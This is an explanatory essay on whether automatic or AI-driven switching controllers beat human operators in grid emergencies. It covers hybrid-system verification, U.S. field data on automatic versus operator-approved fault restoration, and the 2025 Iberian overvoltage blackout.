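# Automatic controllers that outperform people in emergency switching, and how to verify them

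## What a switching controller is, and why it might beat a person in an emergency

A switching system is a physical system whose behaviour changes abruptly when a switch, breaker, valve or control mode changes. Power grids, aircraft, nuclear reactors and heated rooms are all examples. The controller is the device or program that determines which switch to operate and when. Most of the time its job is to keep voltages, heights or temperatures inside a safe envelope, the range of conditions the system must stay within. In an emergency the system is heading out of that envelope, and the right switch may have to move before a person can act. Engineers have long given some of these jobs to automatic devices, and some researchers now want to give more of them to AI.

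### Modes, motion and jumps

Control theorists call the wider class hybrid systems, because they mix smooth change with sudden change. The usual small example is a thermostat. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses a version in which the heater is either off or on. While it is off, the temperature x falls at a rate of 0.1x. While it is on, x changes at a rate of 5 − 0.1x, which moves the temperature towards 50 degrees. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19, and it must come on by 18. It may go off once the temperature rises above 21, and it must go off by 22.

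Those few lines make up a hybrid automaton. It has a finite list of modes (here, off and on). Each mode has an equation for the continuous motion and a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. Each possible jump between modes has its own condition, which determines when the jump can happen and how it changes the variables. With the heater off, the room cools to 19 degrees after about 0.51 units of time, when the heater may switch on, and to 18 after about 1.05, when it must. Because the model allows the switch at any moment in between, anything an engineer proves about the automaton holds whether the relay switches early or late in that interval.

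*Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (Odunlami, Netto and Susuki, 2025) describes a generator that feeds its customers through one of two parallel lines. The rotor's speed follows a smooth equation in which inertia times acceleration equals mechanical power in, minus electrical power out, minus damping. When the current in the working line passes a preset limit, the protection disconnects that line and sends the power down the other. The two lines are identical, so the equations are the same before and after the switch. Most switches on a real grid are more complicated. Odunlami and colleagues also list load shedding (deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running), transformers that change taps to step the voltage up or down, and capacitor banks that support the voltage. They warn that suddenly switching in a capacitor bank can make the voltage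 oscillate.

The voltage on one 11-kilovolt distribution network swung up and down about every 15 minutes. In *Analysis of Tap-Induced Oscillations Observed in an Electrical Distribution System*, Donde and Hiskens (2007) used simulation to work out a likely mechanism. The loss of a supply line left the voltage too low, so the tap changers began stepping it up. At about 400 seconds a timer ran out and a capacitor switched in, which pushed the voltage too high. The tap changers then stepped it back down until the capacitor switched out at about 800 seconds and the cycle started again. Each device was following its own rule. The first investigators' models treated the tap steps as continuous motion and could not reproduce the swings.

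### Where the theory came from

In 1990 DARPA, the US military's research agency, called a meeting in Pacifica, California, about software for commanding land, sea and air forces in real time. Anil Nerode, a logician at Cornell University, recalls in Muehlhauser's interview *Anil Nerode on hybrid systems control* that the first day showed the control-software industry did not know how to write or verify logic-based programs for continuous machines. The organisers asked for position papers by the next day. In his, Nerode defined a system of interacting continuous and logical devices, and stated that a proof would have to show that the mixed sequence of digital and continuous steps always meets the performance specification. The meeting took up that definition the next morning. Wolf Kohn, then an engineer at Boeing, gives a slightly different account in Muehlhauser's other interview, *Wolf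 Kohn on hybrid systems control*, where he recalls that the proposal came out of a conversation he and Nerode had in a corner.

Nerode then used US Army research money to hold a workshop at Cornell in June 1991, and named the field "hybrid systems". A second workshop followed in Lyngby, Denmark, in October 1992, and the two led to the first book on the subject, Grossman, Nerode and colleagues' *Hybrid Systems* (1993). Alur's history of the field lists further workshops at Cornell in 1994 and 1996, before a regular conference began in Berkeley. Computer scientists were also reaching the subject from a different starting point. According to Maler's *Amir Pnueli and the Dawn of Hybrid Systems* (2010), Pnueli had worked for years on proving programs correct, and in 1990 he proposed his own kind of hybrid automaton.

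According to the 1993 book, the most common way to design a digital controller for a continuous machine at the time was "mode switching". Engineers divided the possible conditions into regions, such as climb, descent and level flight, and changed the control law at each boundary. Grossman and colleagues call this ad hoc. They write that even for a small system, it is very hard to identify everything the machine might do, and harder still to work out the effects of a proposed switching scheme.

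### Three senses of "better"

A controller might beat a person in an emergency by being faster, choosing a better action, or performing more consistently. Speed is the time from the first sign of danger to the completed switch. A better action means operating the right breaker or shedding the right amount of load. Consistency means responding as well the hundredth time as the first, at any hour of the day or night.

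The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) accepts in *Ironies of Automation* that a computer will make a decision more quickly than an operator, weigh more dimensions and apply more exact criteria, provided engineers can fully specify the decision. On consistency, Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

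A controller can still be better than a person in some ways and worse in others. The tap changers and the capacitor worked without fatigue, but they repeated the same error every 15 minutes. A very fast controller can also open the wrong breaker before anyone has time to notice the mistake.

IDHEAS-ECA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2022 method for estimating how often operators fail, uses two probabilities. P_c is the chance of a mistake in detecting, understanding, deciding or acting, and P_t is the chance that the operators run out of time. The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t). If P_c were 0.01 and P_t were 0.10, which are invented values, the crew would fail about 11 times in 100. Automation that removed only the shortage of time would reduce that to 1 in 100, while operators who made no such mistakes but were no faster would still fail 10 times in 100.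 "Better than people" has a definite meaning only against a human baseline of figures like these, measured or modelled for the same emergencies that the controller faces.

### The time budget

Speed matters only in relation to the time there is. The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment at which action still helps, and a response succeeds only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time available.

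Henzinger's second example, a railway gate, shows the arithmetic. A train signals its approach 1,000 metres away, travelling at up to 50 metres per second, and the gate must be fully shut by the time the train is 10 metres off. The fastest train covers those 990 metres in 19.8 seconds. The gate needs 10 seconds to come down, which leaves 9.8 seconds to detect the train and decide to lower the gate.

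In an illustrative case, a signaller who takes 3 seconds to notice and 5 to decide has the gate shut after 18 seconds, which is in time. If a second alarm is ringing and the decision takes 8 seconds, the total is 21 and the gate is still moving when the train arrives. An electronic controller that needs a tenth of a second for both steps finishes at 10.1 seconds. Making it ten times faster would gain almost nothing, because the motor takes 10 of those seconds. If trains ran at 100 metres per second, the time available would shrink to 9.9 seconds and no controller could close the gate in time. The railway would need an earlier sensor or a faster gate.

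Both the time required to respond and the time available vary from one emergency to the next. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop where specialists discussed how to estimate the two quantities for reactor operators, with a probability distribution for each. An operator whose average response time is within the time available can still exceed it fairly often if the slow responses are very slow.

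Bainbridge drew a practical rule from the same comparison. Manual shutdown is usable if the plant can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. An analysis published by the NRC found that operators had more time than they needed for manual safety actions in one type of pressurised water reactor, including starting the auxiliary feedwater system by hand.

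### The argument for AI, and the standard reply

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), published weeks after the Iberian blackout of April 2025, argues for putting AI in charge of parts of the grid. Dalrymple is a programme director at ARIA, a British government research funder. In today's control rooms, people watch thousands of data points with the help of automatic systems that follow pre-programmed rules, such as sounding an alarm above a set temperature or starting backup power below a set voltage. An AI system could monitor every data stream at once, from weather to demand, detect warning signs that operators and fixed rules miss, and respond "in milliseconds". It might also save money, because operators do not know in detail how close they are to a blackout and so keep spare fossil-fuel plants running. Balancing the British grid costs over £3 billion a year.

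The point about milliseconds is the weaker half of the argument for AI in particular, because the protection on Odunlami and colleagues' two-line generator already acts without waiting for a person and uses no machine learning. AI would add better choices by recognising a dangerous combination for which no engineer wrote a threshold. Dalrymple offers a plausible mechanism for this but no trial of a controller against operators. The article does not recommend connecting today's models to the grid. Dalrymple thinks that testing can reach only a tiny fraction of the situations a grid may get into, and wants mathematical proof of safety first, which is the purpose of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

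The standard reply is that people are there to handle situations the designers did not foresee. Bainbridge reasons that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the plant relies on an operator to fill the gaps. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, likewise calls for control systems to make use of pilots and operators who can override them in exceptional conditions.

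The reply is right that gaps will remain, but it depends on the person being able to fill them, which Bainbridge doubted. Manual skill fades without use. Operators running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system acts on minimal information. So the human fallback is weakest in fast emergencies, where the case for automation is strongest, and looks much better when there are minutes to think.

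Kohn thinks that large autonomous systems will have to deal with unforeseen events themselves, and describes controllers that learn from sensor data to handle "un-programmed situations". In Kohn's experience, the older method, which combined a model of the process with a model of the safety rules, worked only in fairly closed and steady settings. Kohn also says that engineers have focused far less on designing for safety than on increasing autonomy.

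### Fixed rules, learned rules and how to check them

The reply applies differently to fixed-rule automation and learned controllers. Engineers write the decision rule for a fixed-rule device, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a set limit, and other engineers can read it. A learned controller gets its rule from training on data or simulation. It may respond to patterns that nobody could have written down, so nobody can check the rule by reading it. *Science of Safe AI* describes neural-network controllers as difficult to verify formally, and lists events unlike anything in the training data as a central design problem. A long run of success with fixed-rule devices therefore shows that handing an emergency to a machine can work, but not that a trained network will behave well when the grid does something new.

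Verification means showing that a controller meets its written requirements. In Maler's example, the water level in a nuclear plant must stay within 30 units of its target after a start-up period. Whenever the level strays by more than half a unit, it must return within 150 units of time and stay there for at least 20. A simulation checks whether one run meets this requirement, while formal verification, as Maler describes it, aims to cover all the runs the model allows.

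Validation means showing that the requirements, and the model of the world behind them, are the right ones. (Maler uses the word more loosely, for testing and simulation.) The railway gate shows why both verification and validation matter. A controller with a delay of 8 seconds passes verification because the limit is 9.8. But if a train arrives at 60 metres per second, the gate needs 18 seconds and only 16.5 are available. The proof doesn't cover this case because its model assumed slower trains.

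A controller can fail by not acting when it should, called a missed activation, or by acting when it should not, called a false activation. Fixing one tends to cause the other. Dalrymple imagines an AI system that wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high, which is a false activation. Engineers then add a rule against shutdowns above a certain level of demand. The next time equipment fails when demand is high, the rule blocks a shutdown that is needed. Donde and Hiskens found the same trade-off in their network, where a lower threshold for switching in the capacitor stopped the oscillation but left customers with an unacceptably low voltage. A single mistake can also be both kinds of failure, as in the NRC's example of an operator who switches off the wrong pump and leaves running the one that should have been stopped.

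Any controller that is supposed to outperform people raises four questions. What did it do, on which switch, and how much time did it have? Which people was it compared with, and did they face the same emergencies? Was it checked by proof, simulation, trials or years in service? Who could override it? Bainbridge argued that if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, a supervisor who disagrees with it has no obvious way of knowing which of the two to believe.

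## Restoring power after a line fault: automatic and operator-approved switching compared

When a tree falls on a local power line, the utility has to cut off the damaged stretch and reroute electricity to everyone else. Utilities can do this with a technology called fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR). Some let the software operate the switches by itself, while others require a control-room operator to approve its plan first. So there are field results for the same kind of controller with and without human approval.

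### A fault on a small feeder

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood. Suppose feeder A serves 2,000 customers in three sections. Section 1, nearest the substation, has 600 customers, section 2 has 400 and section 3 has 1,000. Switch S1 joins sections 1 and 2, and switch S2 joins sections 2 and 3. Both are normally closed. At the far end, a normally open tie switch separates section 3 from feeder B, which has its own supply. Now suppose a tree falls on section 2 of feeder A.

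| Step | What happens | Customers without power |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | The substation breaker opens, tries a few times to close again, and locks open | 2,000 |
| Locate | Sensors show that fault current passed through S1 but not S2, so the fault is in section 2 | 2,000 |
| Isolate | S1 and S2 open | 2,000 |
| Restore section 1 | The substation breaker closes | 1,400 |
| Restore section 3 | The tie switch closes, and feeder B supplies section 3 | 400 |
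| Repair | A crew clears the tree and mends the line | 0 |

Closing the tie can overload feeder B. Suppose feeder B has 2.3 megawatts to spare, and before the fault section 3 was drawing 2 megawatts from the grid and another 0.5 from its own rooftop solar panels. If the panels shut off in the outage, section 3 will need 2.5 megawatts from feeder B, which is more than it can spare. If feeder B's breaker then trips, its own customers lose power too. The software described in Oracle's vendor manual, *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)*, therefore calculates the power flows for every possible plan, including the effect of local generation on the faulted section and the load expected later.

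Apostolov's *FLISR Applications for the Protection of Distribution Systems* describes a much simpler design that needs no communications. The tie switch waits, typically for 30 to 60 seconds after its side of the line goes dead, and then closes. On the example feeder, this would send current from feeder B into the damaged section for 100 to 500 milliseconds, until S2 detected the fault and opened. Apostolov considers this acceptable because modern switches can withstand it. Devices that exchange messages directly can avoid closing onto the fault and can restore power in under 200 milliseconds. A central computer typically takes 10 to 60 seconds or more, but it can choose the best route across the whole network if its load estimates are accurate. All these designs run on rules and network models that engineers wrote, so none of them needs a learned controller.

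### The 2014 study

The main comparison of automatic and operator-approved switching is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014). It covers five utilities and 266 FLISR operations between April 2013 and March 2014. Automatic switching typically took less than a minute, while operator-approved switching could take five minutes or more.

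In the approval process described in Oracle's *Generating a Switch Plan with FLISR in Manual Mode*, the operator inspects the software's solutions, accepts or adjusts them, has the software generate a switching plan and reviews that plan. The operator can then carry out each step individually or let the software run them all. The human baseline in the 2014 study is therefore a person checking a computer's work. The study covers people working without FLISR only by estimating how each outage would otherwise have gone.

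| Measure and mode | Estimate without FLISR | Actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, automatic | 231,799 | 104,781 | 55% |
| Customers interrupted, operator-approved | 230,388 | 148,917 | 35% |
| Customer-minutes of interruption, automatic | 20.7 million | 9.8 million | 53% |
| Customer-minutes of interruption, operator-approved | 15.0 million | 7.9 million | 47% |

In the study's headline totals, FLISR spared about 270,000 customers an interruption and saved 38 million customer-minutes, but these detailed figures add up to about 208,000 customers and 18 million customer-minutes. The 38 million customer-minutes saved would be more than the total interruption time estimated from the detailed figures for a year without FLISR. The detailed data may cover fewer outages than the headline totals do. The percentages are safer to use because they follow from the detailed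 data.

### Why the gap in minutes is so much smaller

Automatic switching is 20 percentage points ahead of operator-approved switching on customers interrupted but only 6 points ahead on minutes of interruption. Much of the difference between these two leads arises because the industry counts a customer as interrupted only if the power stays off for about five minutes or longer.

On the worked feeder, suppose the repair takes 90 minutes, and that without FLISR a crew would need 60 minutes to find the fault and work the switches by hand. All 2,000 customers would then count as interrupted, for a total of 132,000 customer-minutes. With automatic switching after one minute, only the 400 customers in section 2 count, a reduction of 80%. If approval delays the switching to six minutes, all 2,000 count and there is no reduction. The delay has a much smaller effect on customer-minutes, which fall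 by 72% to 37,600 with automatic switching and by 65% to 45,600 with approval. Waiting for approval therefore loses less than a tenth of the saving in customer-minutes.

In the real data, automatic switching kept about 127,000 customers out of the interrupted count. If each had waited an extra six minutes for an operator, the total would have risen by about 760,000 customer-minutes, and the reduction in minutes would have been 49% instead of 53%. Delay alone could therefore explain about four points of the six-point gap in minutes, and more than the whole gap in customers. The operators did better than this worst case, since their 35% reduction in interrupted customers implies that they often restored power within five minutes.

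The study is therefore decent evidence that removing the approval step saves a few minutes. It doesn't show whether the software picks better switches than an operator would, because the software drew up the plan in both modes. Nothing physical happens at the five-minute mark, but utilities still have reason to care about it because many US states tie financial incentives to reliability figures built on these counts.

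### Were the two groups comparable?

Nobody assigned feeders to the two modes at random. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, was the only one of the five utilities that still required operator approval at the end of the project. NSTAR, in Massachusetts, moved to full automation during 2013, and the other three were fully automatic. The operator-approved results therefore probably come largely from Houston, so any effect of differences between Houston's grid and the others would be easy to mistake for an effect of operator approval.

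The utilities also chose their feeders differently. CenterPoint put its equipment in central Houston, around the refineries and chemical plants of the ship-channel area, and in less reliable areas to the north. Pepco Holdings, which serves Washington, D.C. and nearby states, picked its worst-performing feeders. Without FLISR, the average interruption would have lasted an estimated 65 minutes per customer in the operator-approved group and 89 in the automatic group.

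The type of outage also matters. FLISR reduced the number of customers interrupted by 37% when a fault cut off a whole feeder and by 55% when it cut off only part of one, almost the same figures as for approved and automatic switching, respectively. If the Houston operators faced more whole-feeder outages, that could explain much of the gap in customers interrupted between the two modes, even if approval made no difference. The study does not break down the two modes by type of outage, so there is no way to check.

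All the reductions also depend on the estimate of what would have happened without FLISR. If the crew on the worked feeder could have switched by hand in 40 minutes rather than 60, the automatic system's saving in minutes would fall from 72% to 62%, even though the system did exactly the same thing.

A fairer test would alternate the same feeders at random between automatic and operator-approved switching. NSTAR came close by operating all 166 of its restoration loops first with operator approval and then without it, but the study gives no separate results for the two periods.

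### When closing a switch is dangerous

The most dangerous false activation on the example feeder would be closing S1 or S2 while a crew is repairing section 2, because the line at both ends of that section is live once FLISR has restored the neighbouring sections.

To prevent this, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, relies on a fixed procedure rather than on the restoration software. Its *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* sets out the steps required before a crew can treat a line as dead. The system operator opens, disables and tags every connection that could supply the line, including any backfeed from a neighbour. Field staff lock open any switch that outsiders could reach. The operator also disables and tags automatic devices and sets remote-controlled switches to local control. The crew then tests the line and connects it to earth before starting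 work. Some of these steps guard against equipment faults rather than bad decisions, since OSHA warns that stray radio waves have been known to operate remote-controlled switches.

Oracle's software takes tags, grounding and crews into account when it selects a plan, but it can use only what someone has recorded, which wouldn't include a passer-by standing next to a fallen wire. An operator in a distant control room can't see that person either, but may have taken a phone call about the wire.

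Dry weather makes it riskier to restore power quickly. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), in California, uses settings that cut the power very quickly when something touches a line. According to PG&E's *Guidebook for Utilities* (2026), these settings protect about 47,000 miles of line and nearly two million customers, and have reduced ignitions by 69% when fire danger is elevated. Under a November 2022 procedure, PG&E operators must disable FLISR, and tag it as disabled, on every circuit where the fast settings are on. They also switch off automatic reclosing, but leave FLISR running on neighbouring circuits where the settings are off. Under another procedure, operators disable FLISR on circuits that feed high fire-risk areas.

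People then do the job that FLISR would have done. PG&E treats every outage as a possible ignition and aims to have someone on site within 60 minutes to patrol the line and restore power. On the feeder in the worked example, 1,600 customers who could have had their power back in a minute might wait an hour or more. PG&E accepts this delay because re-energising a damaged line in dry grass could start a fire.

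In the most dangerous conditions, PG&E makes the automatic opening of switches faster and leaves the closing to people. A line that is throwing sparks has to be shut off before a person could react, but an undamaged section can usually stay off for an hour without causing a fire.

Re-energising a line before a fault has cleared can start a fire. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), by the firm that monitors PG&E's safety for the state regulator, covers 39 preliminary investigations of fires that started between March and September 2025. In five of them, the suspected cause was re-energising a line onto a fault after vegetation had touched it. The monitor's summary does not identify whether FLISR, an ordinary recloser or a person closed the switch. The cases therefore support caution about re-energising, but they don't show that automatic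 restoration is worse at it than operators are. The monitor also found that the fast settings, which it credits with a 65% reduction in ignitions, cause larger outages.

### What utilities check before removing approval

Of the utilities in the 2014 study, NSTAR let the computer act alone only after testing every loop in a mode where the computer worked out the switching sequence and an operator had to validate it. Georgia Power built a simulator to run scenarios against its vendors' software, which removed the need for field trials. CenterPoint planned to try full automation on a limited number of substations and feeders once it had more experience with the equipment.

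Such tests catch practical problems. NSTAR found that its radio coverage was inadequate for FLISR in several places, which could cause a missed activation. The U.S. Department of Energy says communications have to be tougher than the power lines, because the switches must still respond when the lines are down. Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, needed 20 feeder templates to match its network, but vendors had first offered two or three.

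Running with operator approval is a good way to test whether operators agree with the software on ordinary faults, but not on rare ones. Even 266 operations without an error could not rule out an error rate of one in a hundred. The study does not report how many operations were wrong, such as by isolating the wrong section or overloading a neighbour, or what pass mark NSTAR used.

Utilities have kept expanding FLISR since then. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026) reports that the share of National Grid's New York customers on FLISR circuits rose from about 6.4% in March 2024 to about 9%, or some 152,000 customers, a year later. The company is aiming for 60%. PG&E had FLISR on about 30% of its circuits at a cost of $194 million, and a study sponsored by the Department of Energy estimated that it avoided 391 million customer outage minutes. Alabama Power estimates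 that the technology has spared more than a million customers a sustained outage. The PG&E and Alabama Power savings are again estimated relative to having no FLISR, and do not compare automatic with operator-approved switching.

Brian Deaver, who manages research on distribution operations at the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute, told T&D World that no standardised performance testing procedures exist for FLISR. He said the institute is developing test cases and a framework for utilities and vendors to use before full deployment. Deaver thinks the need has grown because designers of early systems could assume that all the power on a feeder came from the substation. Generators are now scattered along the line, which makes it harder to locate a fault and restore service around it.

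## The Iberian blackout of 2025: slow manual switching and ineffective automatic load shedding

In the FLISR study, waiting a few minutes for an operator had a fairly small effect on customers. On 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal went from its first large loss of generation to a complete blackout in 33 seconds. Spanish operators still switched some of their most useful equipment by hand, and they ran out of time. An automatic emergency scheme acted but could not stop the collapse, which other automatic devices had helped to start.

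ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. Its briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as the first overvoltage blackout on the European power system.

### Why a lightly loaded grid has a high voltage

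Frequency, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe, is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. It falls when customers use more power than the generators supply. Voltage varies more from place to place. Spain's main lines run at a nominal 400 kilovolts, but the actual voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth to build up electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars. Equipment can raise the voltage nearby by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power.

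A long line does both at once:

reactive power absorbed = XI² − BV²

Here I is the current, V is the voltage, and X and B are constants of the line. Suppose a line carrying 1,000 megawatts absorbs 180 megavars through the first term and supplies 60 through the second, so it absorbs a net 120. If the flow halves, the first term falls to a quarter, or 45 megavars, and the line now supplies a net 15. Reducing the load on a line therefore tends to raise the voltage.

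A shunt reactor is a coil that absorbs reactive power. Operators connect one when the voltage is too high and disconnect it when the voltage is too low.

### The morning of 28 April

Voltages in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30 but stayed within the normal range, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier findings. That range was wide, with an upper limit of 435 kilovolts on Spain's 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal. A generating unit in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, concluded from its security assessments that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

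Just after noon, power swung back and forth across the grid in two large oscillations. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:07, with a swing about every 1.6 seconds, and the second from 12:19 to 12:21, with a swing about every five seconds. Operators reduced the flow from Spain to France, set the direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed-power mode, and put 11 more transmission lines into service. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that damping, the rate at which a swing dies away, rose from near zero to about 6% in the first oscillation and 4% in the second.

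The operators had good reason to switch in lines. Before the 1996 blackout in western North America, losing two 500-kilovolt lines cut the damping of one oscillation from about 8% to 2%. Power swings on the lines between California and Oregon later grew from 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds.

But the extra lines supplied reactive power, and the lower flow to France left other lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage, although it was still within Spain's limits. The benefit of switching in lines also varies. On a small test grid, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues found that going from two connecting lines to four raised damping from 2.4% to 6.2% when the lines carried a lot of power, but only from 4.9% to 5.3% when they carried little. The Spanish and French operators were following an agreed protocol, and a machine programmed with it would have made the same trade-off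 between damping and voltage, but sooner.

### From 12:32 to zero voltage

At about 12:32 the voltage started to rise quickly. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed in proportion to the power they produced, regardless of the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect from the panel's final report. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars per megawatt, so the drop in output removed roughly 100 megavars of absorption while the voltage was already rising.

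| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and 355 MW of generation is lost |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia's generators lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting to France |
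| 12:33:30 | Voltage reaches zero across the peninsula |

The last time comes from the Spanish government's Committee for the Analysis (2025). By 12:33:18, with smaller losses included, Spain was short by about 2.5 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of its demand.

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars. When the transformer tripped, the grid lost that absorption as well as 355 megawatts of generation, so the voltage rose at other plants and brought them closer to tripping too. Near Badajoz, two substations tripped 0.36 seconds apart, according to times given in Modern Power Systems, which was too fast for any operator to step in between them.

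### The reactors that stayed off

Spain's operators connected and disconnected shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in service. Connecting reactors had helped steady the voltage until then, but operators could not connect the rest in time. According to Albustami and Taha's account of the final report, 2.7 gigavars of reactors were out of service just before the voltage rose, more than 16 times what the grid lost in the Granada trip.

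Operators had switched off some of the reactors only minutes earlier because, as Power Magazine explains, the oscillations had also pulled the voltage low at times, and a connected reactor lowers it further. Reconnecting the reactors required a decision and then a manual procedure.

Operators had 57 seconds from the start of the fast voltage rise, at about 12:32:00, until Granada tripped, and 76 seconds until Badajoz tripped. Albustami and Taha assume a 30-second delay for a manual reactor in their simulations. On that assumption, an operator who recognised the danger within 27 seconds could have connected a reactor before the first trip. But the danger was hard to recognise, because the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kilovolts just before the trip, well inside Spain's limit. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the final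 38 seconds.

An automatic switch would have removed the delay, but it would have needed the right trigger. A reactor near Granada set to connect at 435 kilovolts, or even at Portugal's limit of 420, would still have been off when the transformer tripped. Near Badajoz, where the last readings before the trip were around 430 kilovolts, a setting of 420 would have worked. At Granada, the useful warning was how fast the voltage rose, about 16 or 17 kilovolts in a minute. According to the trade publication Enlit World, the panel recommended that grid operators plan for rapid voltage changes, with suitable alarm settings and enough fast-acting reserves, and address the automatic activation of reactors.

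Automatic reactors can also switch in and out repeatedly, as the capacitor did on Donde and Hiskens's network. On 28 April the voltage was swinging every few seconds, and the controller would have had to distinguish those swings from the lasting rise that followed.

### Why load shedding did not help

Each European grid operator has a system defence plan, a set of automatic measures for emergencies. The main one disconnects customers when the frequency falls too low. If generators supplying 10% of demand fail, disconnecting about 10% of demand restores the balance, and relays can do this far faster than people. Albustami and Taha's simulation uses a typical arrangement, which disconnects 7.5% of demand at each of six steps as the frequency falls from 49 to 48 cycles per second.

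On 28 April the relays worked as designed, disconnecting pumps first and then ordinary customers as the frequency fell. Carbon Brief puts the lowest frequency during the shedding at 48 Hz. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel found that load shedding operated correctly at the transmission level, but that overvoltages were widespread before and during it. Red Eléctrica (2025) likewise wrote that its defence systems activated as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind.

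The relays responded to frequency, which started to fall only at 12:33:19, after the overvoltage had disconnected 2.5 gigawatts. The scheme met its requirements, so it would pass verification, but it would fail validation because those requirements were written for a shortage of power rather than overvoltage. A mathematical proof that the relays shed the right load at each frequency would not have addressed overvoltage either.

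Shedding load also tends to make an overvoltage worse. Many loads absorb reactive power, so disconnecting them removes some of that absorption. It also reduces the current in the lines that fed them, so those lines absorb less reactive power (the XI² term) while still generating it (the BV² term). Albustami and Taha, summarizing the panel's technical findings, list the disconnection of load and pumps among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute. According to Enlit World, the Spanish government's report found only that load shedding may have added to the surge.

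The simulation used a synthetic grid of 2,000 nodes, which Albustami and Taha adjusted to resemble conditions in Spain. The affected area first lost step with its neighbours and separated from them. Load shedding then disconnected 6.6 gigawatts in half a second. Voltages at the plants rose to 1.31 times their nominal level, and the last ten renewable plants and eight conventional units tripped. Load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of generation, but the area ended up with less generation. Every simulated case included load shedding, so the results can't show whether the area would have survived without it. In the real event, load shedding came too late to have started the cascade, and nobody has quantified how much it raised the voltage.

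The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). A voltage violation must last more than 30 seconds to count on Europe's incident scale, so the overvoltage behind the blackout did not qualify.

### What a faster controller would have changed

The panel concluded that only equipment that continuously adjusts its reactive power could have limited the voltage in the final 38 seconds. Such equipment includes generators, some direct-current links and electronic devices called STATCOMs. A solar plant's inverters can make this adjustment within a few hundred milliseconds if the plant is in voltage-control mode, but most of Spain's renewable plants were not in that mode.

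Albustami and Taha reran their simulated collapse with one change at a time. Times in the table are in seconds from when the renewable plants started reducing their output.

| Change | Large plants tripped before separation | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,209 MW | 19 s |
| Renewable plants control voltage | 0 | None within 100 s |
| Plants have no overvoltage relays | 0 | 84 s |
| Grid keeps the reactive absorption of tripped plants | 1,782 MW | 55 s |
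| Most exposed plant starts 4% below its trip voltage, not 1% | 310 MW | 82 s |

Voltage control by the plants was the only one of these four changes that prevented the separation. The result supports the panel's view, but the simulated grid is not Spain's. An earlier version with less extreme conditions did not collapse in any of 57 runs. In the version that did collapse, the voltage rose more slowly than in Spain and the plants then tripped faster. Even the panel's static models reproduce only 3 or 4 of the 16 or 17 kilovolts by which the voltage rose at Granada. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which controls matter than about how many seconds they would have gained.

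Automatic reactors did less well in separate tests on four other benchmark grids. In two cascades, one on a model of the north-eastern North American grid and one on a model of Britain's, fast automatic reactors could not prevent the trips on their own. Manual reactors contributed nothing in the one second that the test allowed. About 70 megavars of extra absorption by the renewable plants was enough in both cases. But the test began with a sudden event, and if Spain had had automatic reactors, they could have started working during the slower voltage rise of the preceding minute.

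Some cascades are too fast for any controller. In one benchmark case, a load disconnection pushed a plant past its trip voltage within 5 milliseconds, but the fastest available device needed 20 milliseconds to start responding. Across the benchmark grids, 60 events raised at least one plant to its trip voltage. For 34 of these events, the method found a fast action that was guaranteed to work. For most of the others, operators would have needed to act beforehand, for example by postponing a switch or reconnecting a reactor.

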